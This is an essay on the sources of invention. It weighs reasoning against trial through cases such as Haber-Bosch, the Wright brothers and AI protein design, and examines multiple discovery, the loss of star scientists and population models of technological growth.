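N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

Chemists had known since the 1880s that high pressure favours the side of a reaction with fewer gas molecules. When nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, four molecules become two, so high pressure favours ammonia. The reaction also gives off heat, so high temperatures favour the original gases, but at low temperatures it is uselessly slow. Haber could therefore work out that he needed high pressure and a catalyst to speed up the reaction at a moderate temperature. At 500°C, raising the pressure from 1 atmosphere to 200 increases the maximum share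 of ammonia in the gas from about 0.1 percent to about 18 percent. Even these deductions needed laboratory work, and Haber had to repeat his measurements after Walther Nernst, whose own theory gave lower values, challenged them in public.

Nobody could calculate which catalyst would work for making ammonia, so Haber tried one metal after another, concentrating on one region of the periodic table. In 1909 he found that osmium worked extremely well. The chemical company BASF, which had taken up the project, bought the world's supply, only a few kilograms.

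*The development of the chemical high pressure method* (Bosch, 1932), the Nobel lecture of the engineer who ran the project, describes the search for a substitute. BASF ran 24 small test reactors day and night for years, and the number of tests eventually reached 20,000. This is the usual example of brute force in chemistry, and a good one, but a hypothesis also guided the search. According to the encyclopedia entry *Mittasch, Alwin*, Alwin Mittasch, the chemist who directed the search, assumed that the metal briefly forms a compound with nitrogen, and remembered that such compounds form best in the presence of certain stable oxides. So the team tested mixtures as well as pure metals. Chance also helped. Late in 1909, a piece of Swedish iron ore turned out to work far better than pure iron because of its impurities.

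The figure of 20,000 tests can also mislead, because most of them probably came after the team had a working catalyst. BASF was already applying for patents on its mixed catalysts in April 1910, about a year after Haber's success with osmium. The team used the later tests to improve the catalyst and find out what ruined it.

The reactors were a separate problem. BASF's first two steel reactor tubes each burst after 80 hours. Bosch suspected nitrogen, but chemical analysis found none in the damaged metal. Bosch had begun as a metallurgist, and he examined the steel under a microscope, a procedure almost unknown in chemical engineering at the time. He found that hydrogen had got into the steel, removed its carbon and left it brittle. The company then tested every metal that might serve as a protective layer, but each one either broke down or let the hydrogen through.

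Bosch solved this problem by reasoning. The wall of the tube had to hold in the gas and withstand the pressure, and Bosch considered using a separate part for each. A thin lining of soft steel could hold the gas, and a thick outer jacket could withstand the pressure. Small holes in the jacket would let out any hydrogen that seeped through the lining before it could build up pressure and do damage. The first reactor built this way worked. Bosch said that the whole development of the process more or less depended on this simple solution.

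BASF opened its first ammonia plant in 1913, after paying for the tests, the burst tubes and the osmium. Bosch said that hundreds of scientists worked on high-pressure processes over some 25 years. The company needed the theory of equilibrium, because without it the researchers might have run 20,000 tests at the wrong pressure, but it also needed the tests, because otherwise it would have had an excellent process and only a few kilograms of catalyst.

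### The Wright brothers

Wilbur and Orville Wright are probably the best example of reasoning producing a major technology, because their main rival had far more of almost everything else. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 from the War Department, about $20,000 more from the Smithsonian, and an engine four times as powerful as the Wrights'. The brothers spent roughly $1,000 from their bicycle shop's profits. Langley's aircraft crashed into the Potomac on both attempts in 1903, the second on December 8, and the Wrights flew nine days later.

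The Wrights had thought harder than Langley about what the problem was. Langley concentrated on power and stability, and reasoned that a larger version of a successful unmanned model would carry a person. The Wrights believed the difficulty was control, as it is with a bicycle, and that a pilot would have to learn it by practice. Wilbur calculated in 1901 that Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer, had spent only about five hours in the air over five years, which nobody would consider enough practice for riding a bicycle through a busy city. The Wrights therefore wanted an aircraft on which they could practise cheaply and often.

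When their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, they went back to the formula:

*L* = *k* × *S* × *V*² × *C*

Here *L* is the lift, *S* the wing area, *V* the airspeed, and *C* a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The constant *k* accounts for air density. Engineers generally took it to be 0.005, which they credited to Smeaton, who had also experimented on steam engines. The Wrights worked out from their own flights that it should be about 0.0033. Anyone using the old value would expect about 50 percent more lift than they got.

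That explained only part of the shortfall in lift, so in the autumn of 1901 the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel out of a wooden box and a fan. They quickly tested as many as 200 small model wings and carefully measured nearly 50 of them. The next year they made between 700 and 1,000 glides. They also worked out a theory of propellers that treated each blade as a wing moving in a circle, and produced a pair that converted about three quarters of the engine's power into thrust.

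The Wrights and Langley each tried one full-size powered design, and only the Wrights' succeeded, but the Wrights ran many more experiments than Langley. Each of Langley's manned trials required a houseboat and a catapult and would probably destroy the aircraft, whereas the Wrights could test a wing in minutes and a glider several times an hour. Much of their reasoning was about how to run more trials with very little money, so their success also fits the view that technology comes from repeated trial.

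The Wrights also needed things that thought alone could not have supplied a century earlier. George Cayley had set out the basic layout of an aeroplane by 1809, with fixed wings for lift and a separate source of thrust, but no engine was light enough to fly with. By 1903, a mechanic in the Wrights' shop could build a usable petrol engine in a few weeks. Yet Langley had a better engine and still failed, which is difficult to explain by resources or by the state of technology at the time.

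### Proteins

The LessWrong commenter who called reason the dominant bottleneck used proteins as the main example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. The commenter argued that quantum mechanics governs all of this in principle, so a million super-Einsteins with a thousand years to think could surely produce a theory of proteins that nobody had ever seen.

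Perhaps protein shapes could be predicted from physics alone, but scientists who tried did not get very far. By 2011 a supercomputer built for the purpose could simulate the folding of some small, fast-folding proteins, but most proteins were out of reach. AlphaFold learned instead from about 170,000 laboratory structures and the sequences of related proteins from many species. The sequences help because two positions in a chain that tend to mutate together probably touch in the folded protein. Designing a network that could use such clues took a great deal of reasoning. But at $100,000 per structure, a common estimate, the laboratory structures had cost about $17 billion, much of it public money, not counting the many failed attempts to determine other structures.

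Predicting the shape of an existing protein is also easier than designing a new one that does something useful. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. For one target, an immune receptor, the model proposed how two proteins might fit together, then wrote programs to explore shapes that would allow that fit. This is close to what the commenter had in mind.

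*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that GPT-6.2 designed 322 small proteins, each to bind to one of five targets. In laboratory tests, 35 of them (10.9 percent) did so, with at least one success for every target. Specialised biology models had supplied the amino acid sequences and chosen which ones to test, so the successes did not come from general reasoning alone. The makers of RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had reported a success rate of 19 percent.

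One in nine is a high success rate compared with what designers had before the recent AI tools, when they often had to test thousands of candidates for each target. If each design has an independent 10.9 percent chance of binding, testing 20 designs gives a 90 percent chance of at least one success. If each had a one in a thousand chance, testing 20 would give only a 2 percent chance. A laboratory can easily test 20 proteins, but it still has to test them because the designers can't tell beforehand which ones will bind.

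GPT-6.2 did much better when it started from a protein that already worked. According to 凤凰网, 128 of 182 redesigned sequences (70 percent) for the binding loops of small antibodies still bound to their targets. Evolution and earlier laboratory work had already done much of the searching. Binding is only the first thing a protein drug has to do. The critic told the commenter that only experiments can show how proteins behave in living cells, which is a later and harder stage that these tests did not reach.

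### Counting events

Four cases prove little in general, since anyone could pick four others. In the 1960s, two teams working for the American government tried to study the question more systematically and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

*Project Hindsight* (1969), a report by the Department of Defense's Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, examined what the department had gained from its spending on research. Teams of specialists compared 20 weapons and other military systems, including missiles, torpedoes and a cargo plane, with earlier equipment for the same purpose and identified what was new. They traced each novelty back to "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it. Of the 710 events they documented, about 91 percent counted as technology and 9 percent as science. Only 0.3 percent of all the events came from undirected research,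 in which scientists pursue knowledge without a practical problem in view.

The National Science Foundation, which funds a good deal of undirected research, sponsored its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES), published by the IIT Research Institute in 1968. The institute traced five civilian innovations and classed about 70 percent of the events behind them as research done without a practical mission.

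| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 military systems | 5 civilian innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder |
| How far back | To 1945 | About 50 years, sometimes more |
| Events | 710 | About 340 |
| Share from undirected research | 0.3 percent | About 70 percent |

Most of the difference probably comes from the second row. Hindsight's teams found that undirected research took 20 years or more to appear in a weapon, against about nine years for basic research aimed at a specific problem. But most of their events fell within the 18 years from 1945 to 1963, so they excluded nearly all the undirected research that could have mattered. In TRACES, research without a mission was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation, so a cut-off like Hindsight's would have removed much of it. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering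 admitted that the project had not examined the role of basic science, and that people who knew no wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor.

Both studies also gave every event the same weight, so the transistor could count for no more than an improved torpedo seal. The choice of products affected the results too. Hindsight covered equipment that the military had ordered for a known purpose, so it is not surprising that 61 percent of the events were aimed at a specific system. A study that starts from the contraceptive pill will inevitably find decades of research on hormones.

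*Project Hindsight*, a 1967 article by Sherwin and Isenson, is better evidence on a different question, how far engineers can plan ahead. It reported that new systems outperformed old ones mainly because of many innovations working together, and that only 10 percent of these innovations existed when engineers designed the older system. However well those engineers reasoned, they could not have used components that nobody had made yet. In at least three projects, including the Lance missile, development began after the military was assured that all the necessary knowledge was in hand. For Lance, 41 percent of the events happened after that. The engineers had extrapolated too optimistically from experience, and they found out what they didn't know by trying to build the missile.

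Whether trial or theory gets more credit for the ammonia process depends on where the history starts and what is counted. A history that starts in 1909, just after Haber had found osmium, shows a company running thousands of tests, while one that starts in the 1880s also includes the theory that led Haber to use high pressure. Counting tests favors trial over theory by something like 20,000 to one. A count of decisive ideas might instead list high pressure, the mixed catalyst and the lined reactor, and reasoning played a large part in all three. Neither count is wrong, but someone who knows the history can predict the result from the choice of unit.

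In *The dual frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones used citations to link 4.8 million American patents and 32 million scientific papers, a nearly complete set rather than selected examples. A patent that cites a paper is one step from science, a patent that cites no papers but cites one of those patents is two steps away, and so on. Sixty-one percent of patents connect to a paper through such a chain, and 80 percent of papers with at least one citation connect forward to a patent. Where a link existed, the typical distance was two to four steps. Patents that cited papers directly also tended to have more influence on later patents. One of the researchers told Kellogg Insight, their business school's magazine, that the links were more widespread than expected.

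This is strong evidence that science and invention are connected, but weaker evidence that one causes the other. Inventors and their lawyers cite earlier work chiefly to mark out what is legally new, so a patent may cite a paper that the inventor never used. Patents are at least as likely to omit science that the inventor did use, such as Newton's laws, because people don't cite what they learned at school. The 61 percent also includes inventions several steps removed from any paper, so counting only direct citations would give a lower figure. The other 39 percent of patents had no link to a paper at any distance, so many inventions may not have depended on recent science.

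None of these studies compared reasoning with trial directly. Hindsight and TRACES sorted research mainly by its purpose, and Ahmadpoor and Jones sorted documents into papers and patents, but scientists run many experiments and engineers do a lot of calculation. Haber found that osmium worked as a catalyst by trying one metal after another, and Bosch worked out his reactor lining by reasoning, yet these standards would probably class Haber's work as science and Bosch's as technology.

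## Would the inventions have come without the people credited with them?

Nobody can test whether someone else would have invented the separate condenser if James Watt had died as a child, or how much later. But sometimes two or more people independently made the same invention or discovery at about the same time, and in those cases it would apparently have come without any one of them. People who think genius is overrated rely heavily on these cases, which are known as simultaneous inventions or multiples.

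Removing someone from history could change what people discovered, when they discovered it, or only who got credit for it. Evidence about one of these is often weak evidence about the others.

### The argument from duplicates

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Four astronomers, for instance, observed sunspots soon after the telescope became available. Ogburn and Thomas thought that ability mattered, but that a large population always contains some very able people, so only the knowledge and equipment available to those people change from one period to another. They considered the steamboat inevitable, for example, once boats and steam engines existed.

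The sociologist Robert Merton took the argument further in 1961, using 264 cases. He held that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge has accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem (quoted in Simonton, *Creativity in Science*, 2004). He thought that even discoveries with a single discoverer were mostly "forestalled multiples", in which rivals were close behind and stopped when they heard the news. The historian of science John Hedley Brooke considers this one of Merton's more plausible arguments, and notes that Merton supported it by pointing to how much scientists worry about priority.

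Scientists have reason to worry that somebody will beat them to a result. In a 1966 survey that Clancy describes in *How common is independent discovery?*, 63 percent of 1,947 academics said this had happened to them at least once. But Merton's claim is hard to refute, because even a discovery that only one person made counts as a multiple cut short.

Calculus is probably the most famous multiple discovery. Isaac Newton worked out his version in 1665 and 1666 but published no full account until 1704. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz worked out his in 1675 and published it in 1684. Newton sent Leibniz two letters about his mathematics in 1676, so Muthukrishna is wrong to write that the two never communicated. Leibniz's notebooks show that he already had the essentials by 1676, so historians still accept that he found calculus independently.

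Mathematicians would probably have had calculus at about the same time without Newton, since most of them learned it from Leibniz's publications. Without Leibniz, they might have waited another twenty years and would have had a clumsier notation. British mathematicians kept Newton's notation, and historians partly blame that choice for their falling behind mathematicians on the Continent during the eighteenth century. So Leibniz may have changed both when mathematicians got calculus and what they could easily do with it, even though Newton had found it first.

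Natural selection is a similar case. Charles Darwin had sketched the theory in 1842 but had not published it when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay containing the same idea in 1858. Both had read Thomas Malthus on population and spent years studying animals in distant countries, so similar exposure helps to explain why they agreed. Muthukrishna concludes that we would have discovered evolution through Wallace if Darwin had never been born. That is probably right for the idea itself. Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner, had already described natural selection in 1831 in the appendix to a book about timber for ships, but hardly anyone noticed.

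But having the idea was only part of the achievement. The Linnean Society in London heard papers by Darwin and Wallace in July 1858, and its president later said that the year had brought no revolutionary discoveries. Biologists took evolution seriously after *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859, presenting evidence Darwin had gathered over twenty years about pigeons, fossils, island birds and much else. Wallace might have persuaded them eventually, but nobody knows how long it would have taken.

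### How many duplicates would chance produce?

Separate inventors sometimes come up with the same thing even when no invention is bound to happen, so duplicates don't prove that inventions are inevitable. People usually infer that they are and, as the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) spelled out, that inventors should therefore be interchangeable.

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, explained this in 1963 by comparing possible discoveries to 1,000 apples on a tree, and scientists to 1,000 blindfolded men reaching for them at random. Some apples will be grabbed by two or three men, and many won't be touched by anyone.

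Each man has a one in 1,000 chance of grabbing a particular apple, so each apple gets one hand on average. The number of hands on an apple then almost exactly follows the Poisson distribution, which gives the frequency of rare events that happen independently of one another. If the average is μ, the chance of exactly *k* hands is

*P*(*k*) = μ^*k* × e^(−μ) / *k*!

With μ equal to 1, the chance that nobody finds an idea is e^(−1), or 36.8 percent. The chance of exactly one discoverer is also 36.8 percent, the chance of two is 18.4 percent, and the chance of three is 6.1 percent. The table compares these figures with Merton's cases. The last column is for ten exceptional scientists instead of 1,000 equal ones. Each of the ten has a one in ten chance of finding any given idea, and nobody else has any chance.

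| Discoverers | 1,000 ideas, 1,000 equal scientists | Merton's cases | 1,000 ideas, ten exceptional scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | Unknown | 349 |
| 1 | 368 | Not counted | 387 |
| 2 | 184 | 179 | 194 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 | 57 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 | 0 |

The model with 1,000 equal scientists produces 264 multiples, which happens to be Merton's total. Yet no discovery in the model is inevitable, and more than a third of the ideas go undiscovered.

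The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested this model in the 1970s. According to *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of his own publications, the Poisson distribution accounted for almost all the variation in the counts by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. He concluded that chance was too important for either the genius theory or the theory of social inevitability to hold. A later analysis of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors favoured chance as the explanation, followed by the spirit of the times. Kelly cites Simonton for the finding that inventors are interchangeable, but Simonton also inferred that scientists miss a large proportion of possible discoveries.

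The model also gives the chance that an idea would have been found without its discoverer. Suppose Smith, one of the 1,000 equal scientists, finds an idea. This doesn't change the odds for the other 999, who still find each idea about once on average. So there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them finds it too, and a 37 percent chance that nobody would have found it without Smith, at least in that period. For a 95 percent chance that someone else finds it, ideas would need to average about three discoverers each, and 84 percent of all discoveries would then be multiples.

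The model fits poorly at the bottom of the table, where it predicts at most one case with six or more discoverers and Merton had 11. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found that four separate collections, including Merton's and Simonton's list of 1,434 multiples, contain more such cases than a Poisson distribution predicts. Some problems probably attract many researchers while most attract hardly any, so no single average fits them all. Li and colleagues still agree with Merton that discoveries are inevitable, but a collection of multiples can't show this, however the numbers are distributed, because it leaves out ideas that only one person found and ideas that nobody found.

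### Replaceable by whom?

The two imaginary worlds in the table differ completely in how much ability matters, but a historian could hardly tell them apart by their counts. In the world with ten exceptional scientists, any one of them is fairly replaceable, since there is a 61 percent chance that at least one of the other nine would find the same idea. Losing all ten would end discovery. If someone was replaceable, other people could have done the work, but those people may have been just as unusual.

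Merton, whom people often cite against the idea of genius, examined the career of the physicist Lord Kelvin and found at least 32 discoveries that other scientists also made. It took about 30 of them, several also famous, to match what Kelvin did. Merton concluded that a genius is someone who does alone what would otherwise take many people. He called the choice between heroic and social theories of discovery a "false disjunction", in a passage that *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) reproduces.

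Simonton describes an informal experiment by Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate who studied problem solving, that raises the same question. On eight occasions, Simon asked a colleague who was good at applied mathematics, over lunch, for a smooth formula to fit some data. The data followed one simple curve for large values and a straight line for small ones. Five of the eight found a formula within minutes, and it was Max Planck's formula for the radiation from a hot body, part of the work for which he won a Nobel Prize.

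This shows that a discovery can look harder than it was. But Simon chose capable colleagues, gave them clean data and told them what to look for. They also matched only what Planck had done by October 1900, which was to find a formula that fitted the measurements. Simon didn't ask them to derive it, as Planck did in December by assuming that energy comes in separate amounts, which was the beginning of quantum theory.

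### When are two inventions the same?

Every count of multiple inventions depends on a judgment that two people did the same thing. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, examined about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970 for *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). He found some parallel effort in 105 of them, or 55 percent. He included the transistor because Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a similar device in 1926, although Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have made it work with the materials of the time. Only 72 of the inventions, or 38 percent, had more than one success or near-success.

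Potter also had to exclude copies. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently started only after getting hold of a sample of Goodyear's. In many other cases, Potter could not be sure who had known what.

Automated searches don't avoid these problems. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Li et al., 2025) reports a check of 80 scientific papers, of which 64 counted as simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of the 64, the same authors had spread their findings over several publications. Li and colleagues treated papers as simultaneous discoveries if later work cited them in place of the same older paper, but this can happen to two papers that make different discoveries. Their examples include the double helix of DNA, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently of James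 Watson and Francis Crick in 1953. Watson had seen one of Franklin and Gosling's X-ray photographs, and Crick had read a report of Franklin's measurements, so the two pairs were hardly independent.

The most heated argument about definitions has been over patents. American law is supposed to grant them only for inventions that would not have been obvious to others in the field. Lemley (2011), a Stanford law professor, argued in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that the great majority of inventions, including the most important, are made independently by several people at roughly the same time. Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day as Alexander Graham Bell. The US Supreme Court found that Samuel Morse and three others had invented the telegraph so close together in time that none could have taken the idea from the others. Lemley concluded that the usual theory of patents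 would require denying them to most major inventions, and suggested that patents might be better justified as prizes that encourage inventors to race.

Mark Lemley wrote that Edison "did not invent the light bulb in any meaningful sense", because Edison had only found a better filament for a lamp that William Sawyer and Albon Man had already developed. John Howells and Ron Katznelson disputed this in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), a summary on the patent-law site IPWatchdog. They pointed out that Sawyer and Man's lamps lasted only a few hours, while Edison's lasted about a hundred times longer. The courts had also held Sawyer and Man's patent invalid, which Lemley did not mention. Howells and Katznelson denied that anyone had matched Edison's invention at the time, and they objected similarly to Lemley's account of the Wright brothers.

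In *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley replied that his article covered 33 inventions, and that his critics had examined only four and accepted his history of two of those. They had not disputed his account of the telephone or the telegraph, and had ignored Joseph Swan, who developed a competing light bulb in England. Lemley said he had never denied that Edison and the Wrights made useful contributions. He had argued that their improvements were incremental and often came at about the same time as other people's. Howells and Katznelson answered that he had changed the subject from simultaneous invention to "sequential improvement", which they said everybody already accepted.

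Whether the light bulb would have come without Edison depends on what counts as the invention. About twenty people before him had made a wire or strip of carbon glow inside a glass bulb. But if the invention is a lamp durable and economical enough to light a city, Swan is the only serious rival, and his early lamps lacked the high resistance that made Edison's affordable to wire up. Howells and Katznelson therefore have the stronger argument about Edison. Still, two or three weak examples don't refute a claim about 33 inventions, and Lemley's case for the telegraph looks strong.

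Howells and Katznelson also noted that patent interferences were extremely rare. Until 2013 the American patent office held these proceedings when two applicants claimed the same invention, to decide who had made it first. Counting interferences is a much stricter test than Lemley's, and probably too strict. An inventor who hears that a rival has filed may drop the project or claim something slightly different, and neither would lead to an interference.

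### How long would the world have waited?

A list of multiples can't show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person found. Clancy therefore looked for studies that start from all the work in a field. In an almost complete archive of protein structures, more than one team was independently working on the same or a closely related structure in 2.9 percent of cases. In patents, there were 1,329 interference decisions between 1998 and 2014, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications, a rate of 0.02 percent.

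Clancy used the scientific rate to estimate how long it would take someone else to make a discovery that the original researchers had missed. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 percent chance each year of publishing an idea, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years, and the average wait would be 33 to 50 years. So most research is not inevitable on any timescale the researchers would care about.

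However, most research is also not very important, and important problems attract more people. The busiest group of similar proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. For illustration, Clancy assumes a 10 percent chance each year that someone else will discover an important idea. The chance of a twenty-year gap then falls to 12 percent, and the average wait is ten years. On that assumption, the person who discovers an important idea gives the world about ten extra years of it, which is a great deal if the idea is an antibiotic.

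Potter's inventions allow another rough estimate. In the Poisson model, 38 percent of inventions have more than one inventor when the average is about 0.9. At that average, there is a 59 percent chance that someone else would make, or nearly make, a given invention at about the same time. The chance that someone else would eventually make it would be higher, because that includes later inventors.

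An idea probably depends most on one person when nobody can foresee its importance, since few people will be looking for it. Potter suspects that this danger is small, because his list includes inventions that people recognised as important only afterwards, but he admits that he did not separate these from the rest. Gregor Mendel published his rules of inheritance in 1866, but they had little influence until 1900, when Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns reported the same rules and then gave Mendel the credit. If they found the rules without his help, which historians dispute in de Vries's case, biologists would have discovered the same rules and begun to use them at the same time without Mendel.

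A large community of able people can also miss things for a long time. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians were partly isolated from each other. Clancy quotes the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. The United States had plenty of mathematicians, but apparently too few worked on that subject.

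### What happens when scientists disappear

Deaths and dismissals provide a more direct test than duplicates, because researchers can observe what happened without the person. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. It compared their co-authors with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators had lived. After the death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The loss was concentrated among co-authors who worked on similar ideas, and physical distance mattered less, which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas and not just a nearby colleague's help.

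A drop of 5 to 8 percent is modest, and we can infer little from it about whether the field as a whole suffered. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, examined whole fields after the early deaths of 452 star scientists. Former collaborators published less in the star's field, but scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8 percent more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share became highly cited.

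Other people filled the gap these stars left, but with different work. A star who lived longer would probably have kept the field on its old course, partly because outsiders hesitate to challenge a leader whose allies control journals and grants. This is strong evidence that individuals affect what a field discovers, but it doesn't show that the stars reasoned especially well, and in some fields they seem to have been delaying better ideas.

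Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compared the loss of people with the loss of resources. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from universities, and during the Second World War Allied bombing destroyed many university buildings. Both affected some science departments much more than others, for reasons largely unrelated to how productive those departments were becoming. When a department lost 10 percent of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations, and the drop lasted for decades. Losing 10 percent of its buildings reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. Losing star scientists did the most damage, because they attract other good scientists.

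This finding is a serious problem for the view that resources matter and individuals don't. But money could rebuild a laboratory within a few years, whereas a department that had lost its best people had trouble recruiting equally good ones. A permanent shortage of money might have done more harm than a bomb. The study also measures losses to German and Austrian departments, not to science as a whole, and many of the dismissed scientists carried on working abroad. Moser, Voena and Waldinger's *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014) found that patenting by American inventors rose 31 percent in the émigré chemists' fields, compared with the fields of other German chemists. Most of the increase came from researchers who were new to those fields. The refugees seem to have changed where the work happened and which problems Americans worked on.

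### Ability and luck

Unlike these studies, *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) measured ability before people's careers began. It used scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which teenagers attempt six hard problems for up to 42 points, and traced the later careers of people who competed between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point went with 2.6 percent more mathematics publications and 4.5 percent more citations. Compounded over ten points, that is about 29 percent more publications and 55 percent more citations. An Olympiad gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, perhaps the highest honour in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best programmes.

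Everyone in the comparison was exceptional by ordinary standards, so it is hard to argue that ability stops mattering above some modest level. The scores partly reflect training, and mathematics depends on reasoning more than most fields do, so the result may not carry over to engine building. Ability had a large effect, but the study also contains good evidence that people's circumstances did too. Among participants with the same score, those from low-income countries later produced 34 percent fewer publications and received 56 percent fewer citations than those from high-income countries.

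Luck accounts for much of what remains. *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) examined the careers of 2,887 physicists and found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other in the sequence. If skill at choosing and solving problems grew steadily with experience, the best work should come late more often. Many scientists do their best-known work fairly young, but in these data that is because they publish more papers then.

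The team's model separates a scientist's contribution from luck:

*c* = *Q* × *p*

Here *c* is the number of citations a paper receives in ten years. *Q* is specific to each scientist and stays about the same throughout a career, while *p* is drawn at random for each paper, from the same distribution for everyone. A physicist with three times the *Q* of a colleague gets three times as many citations with the same luck. But *p* varies more than *Q*, so if we compare one paper by each, the colleague's will often have more citations. The difference between them becomes clear only over many papers, as the luck averages out.

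Scientists who publish more papers also have a better chance that one of them will be exceptionally lucky. Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, starts from a different theory and similarly concludes that scientists who want to produce more creative ideas must also risk producing more uncreative ones. A single famous discovery is therefore poor evidence of exceptional ability, since a productive scientist with an ordinary *Q* could have made it by luck. A long run of highly cited papers is much better evidence, although a high *Q* could also come from a rich laboratory or a reputation that makes people cite whatever the scientist writes.

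## Do larger and better connected groups invent more?

A population of a million should include about ten times as many clever people and lucky people as a population of 100,000. The larger population should therefore invent more, even if its members are individually no better at inventing. According to the collective brain hypothesis, people also have to learn from one another, since otherwise everyone would start from nothing.

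The economist Michael Kremer used the argument about numbers to explain a million years of history. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumed that a person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are. Because ideas are non-rival, technology then improves at a rate proportional to the population. Kremer also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that for most of history better technology produced more people rather than richer ones. In symbols:

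growth rate of technology = *g* × *p*

growth rate of population = *g* × *p* / (1 − α)

Here *p* is the population, *g* is the average person's inventiveness, and α is the percentage by which output rises when 1 percent more people work the same land.

Under these equations, each time the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long, and the population becomes infinite on a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a similar curve to population estimates and put the resulting date, Friday, 13 November 2026, in the title of their article. Kremer's explanation for why growth slowed instead is that incomes eventually rose, and people with higher incomes had fewer children.

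Until about 1960 the prediction fits surprisingly well. World population grew by less than 0.00073 percent a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073 percent a year from then until 1600. By 1960 it had reached three billion and was growing by 2 percent a year. The ancient figures are rough, but growth clearly sped up. It could also have sped up because each invention made the next one easier, regardless of how many people there were. Kremer argues that if this were the reason, technology would have kept accelerating after the Second World War, which it did not.

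Kremer also looked for places that had gone without contact. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and nearly cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from one another. By 1500 their technology ranked in the same order as their land area, with the Old World first, then the Americas, which had cities and calendars, then Australia and finally Tasmania. Population density followed a similar pattern.

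| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

Kremer calculated that the chance of this ranking would be only 1 in 24 if technology had nothing to do with initial population. But this calculation assumes that nothing else that helps technology increases with land area. A larger landmass also has more kinds of wild plants and animals to domesticate, which is exposure rather than scale. The model also fits the ranking better than it fits the population densities. When Kremer set it to match the Old World, it predicted less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas.

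The evidence suggests that isolation and small populations are bad for technology, but it can't show how people invented things. In Kremer's words, a larger population has more people "lucky or smart enough" to have new ideas, and his equations would be the same if every invention came from reasoning.

### Skills lost in Tasmania

People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, before the sea rose. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians, 200 kilometres to the north, had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net. The Tasmanians had given up bone tools. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none after about 3,500 years ago.

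The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, explained this by the number of people from whom a Tasmanian could learn. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but occasionally somebody does better through a mistake, a lucky guess or an experiment, and the next generation copies that person instead. With more learners, the best of them is likely to be better. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

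Δ*z* = −α + β × (0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *N* is the number of learners, α measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β measures how much the copies vary. (This α is unrelated to Kremer's.) Skill improves if *N* is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577) and declines if *N* is smaller. The table shows how quickly this threshold rises as a skill gets harder to copy.

| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Learners needed to keep it |
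|---|---|
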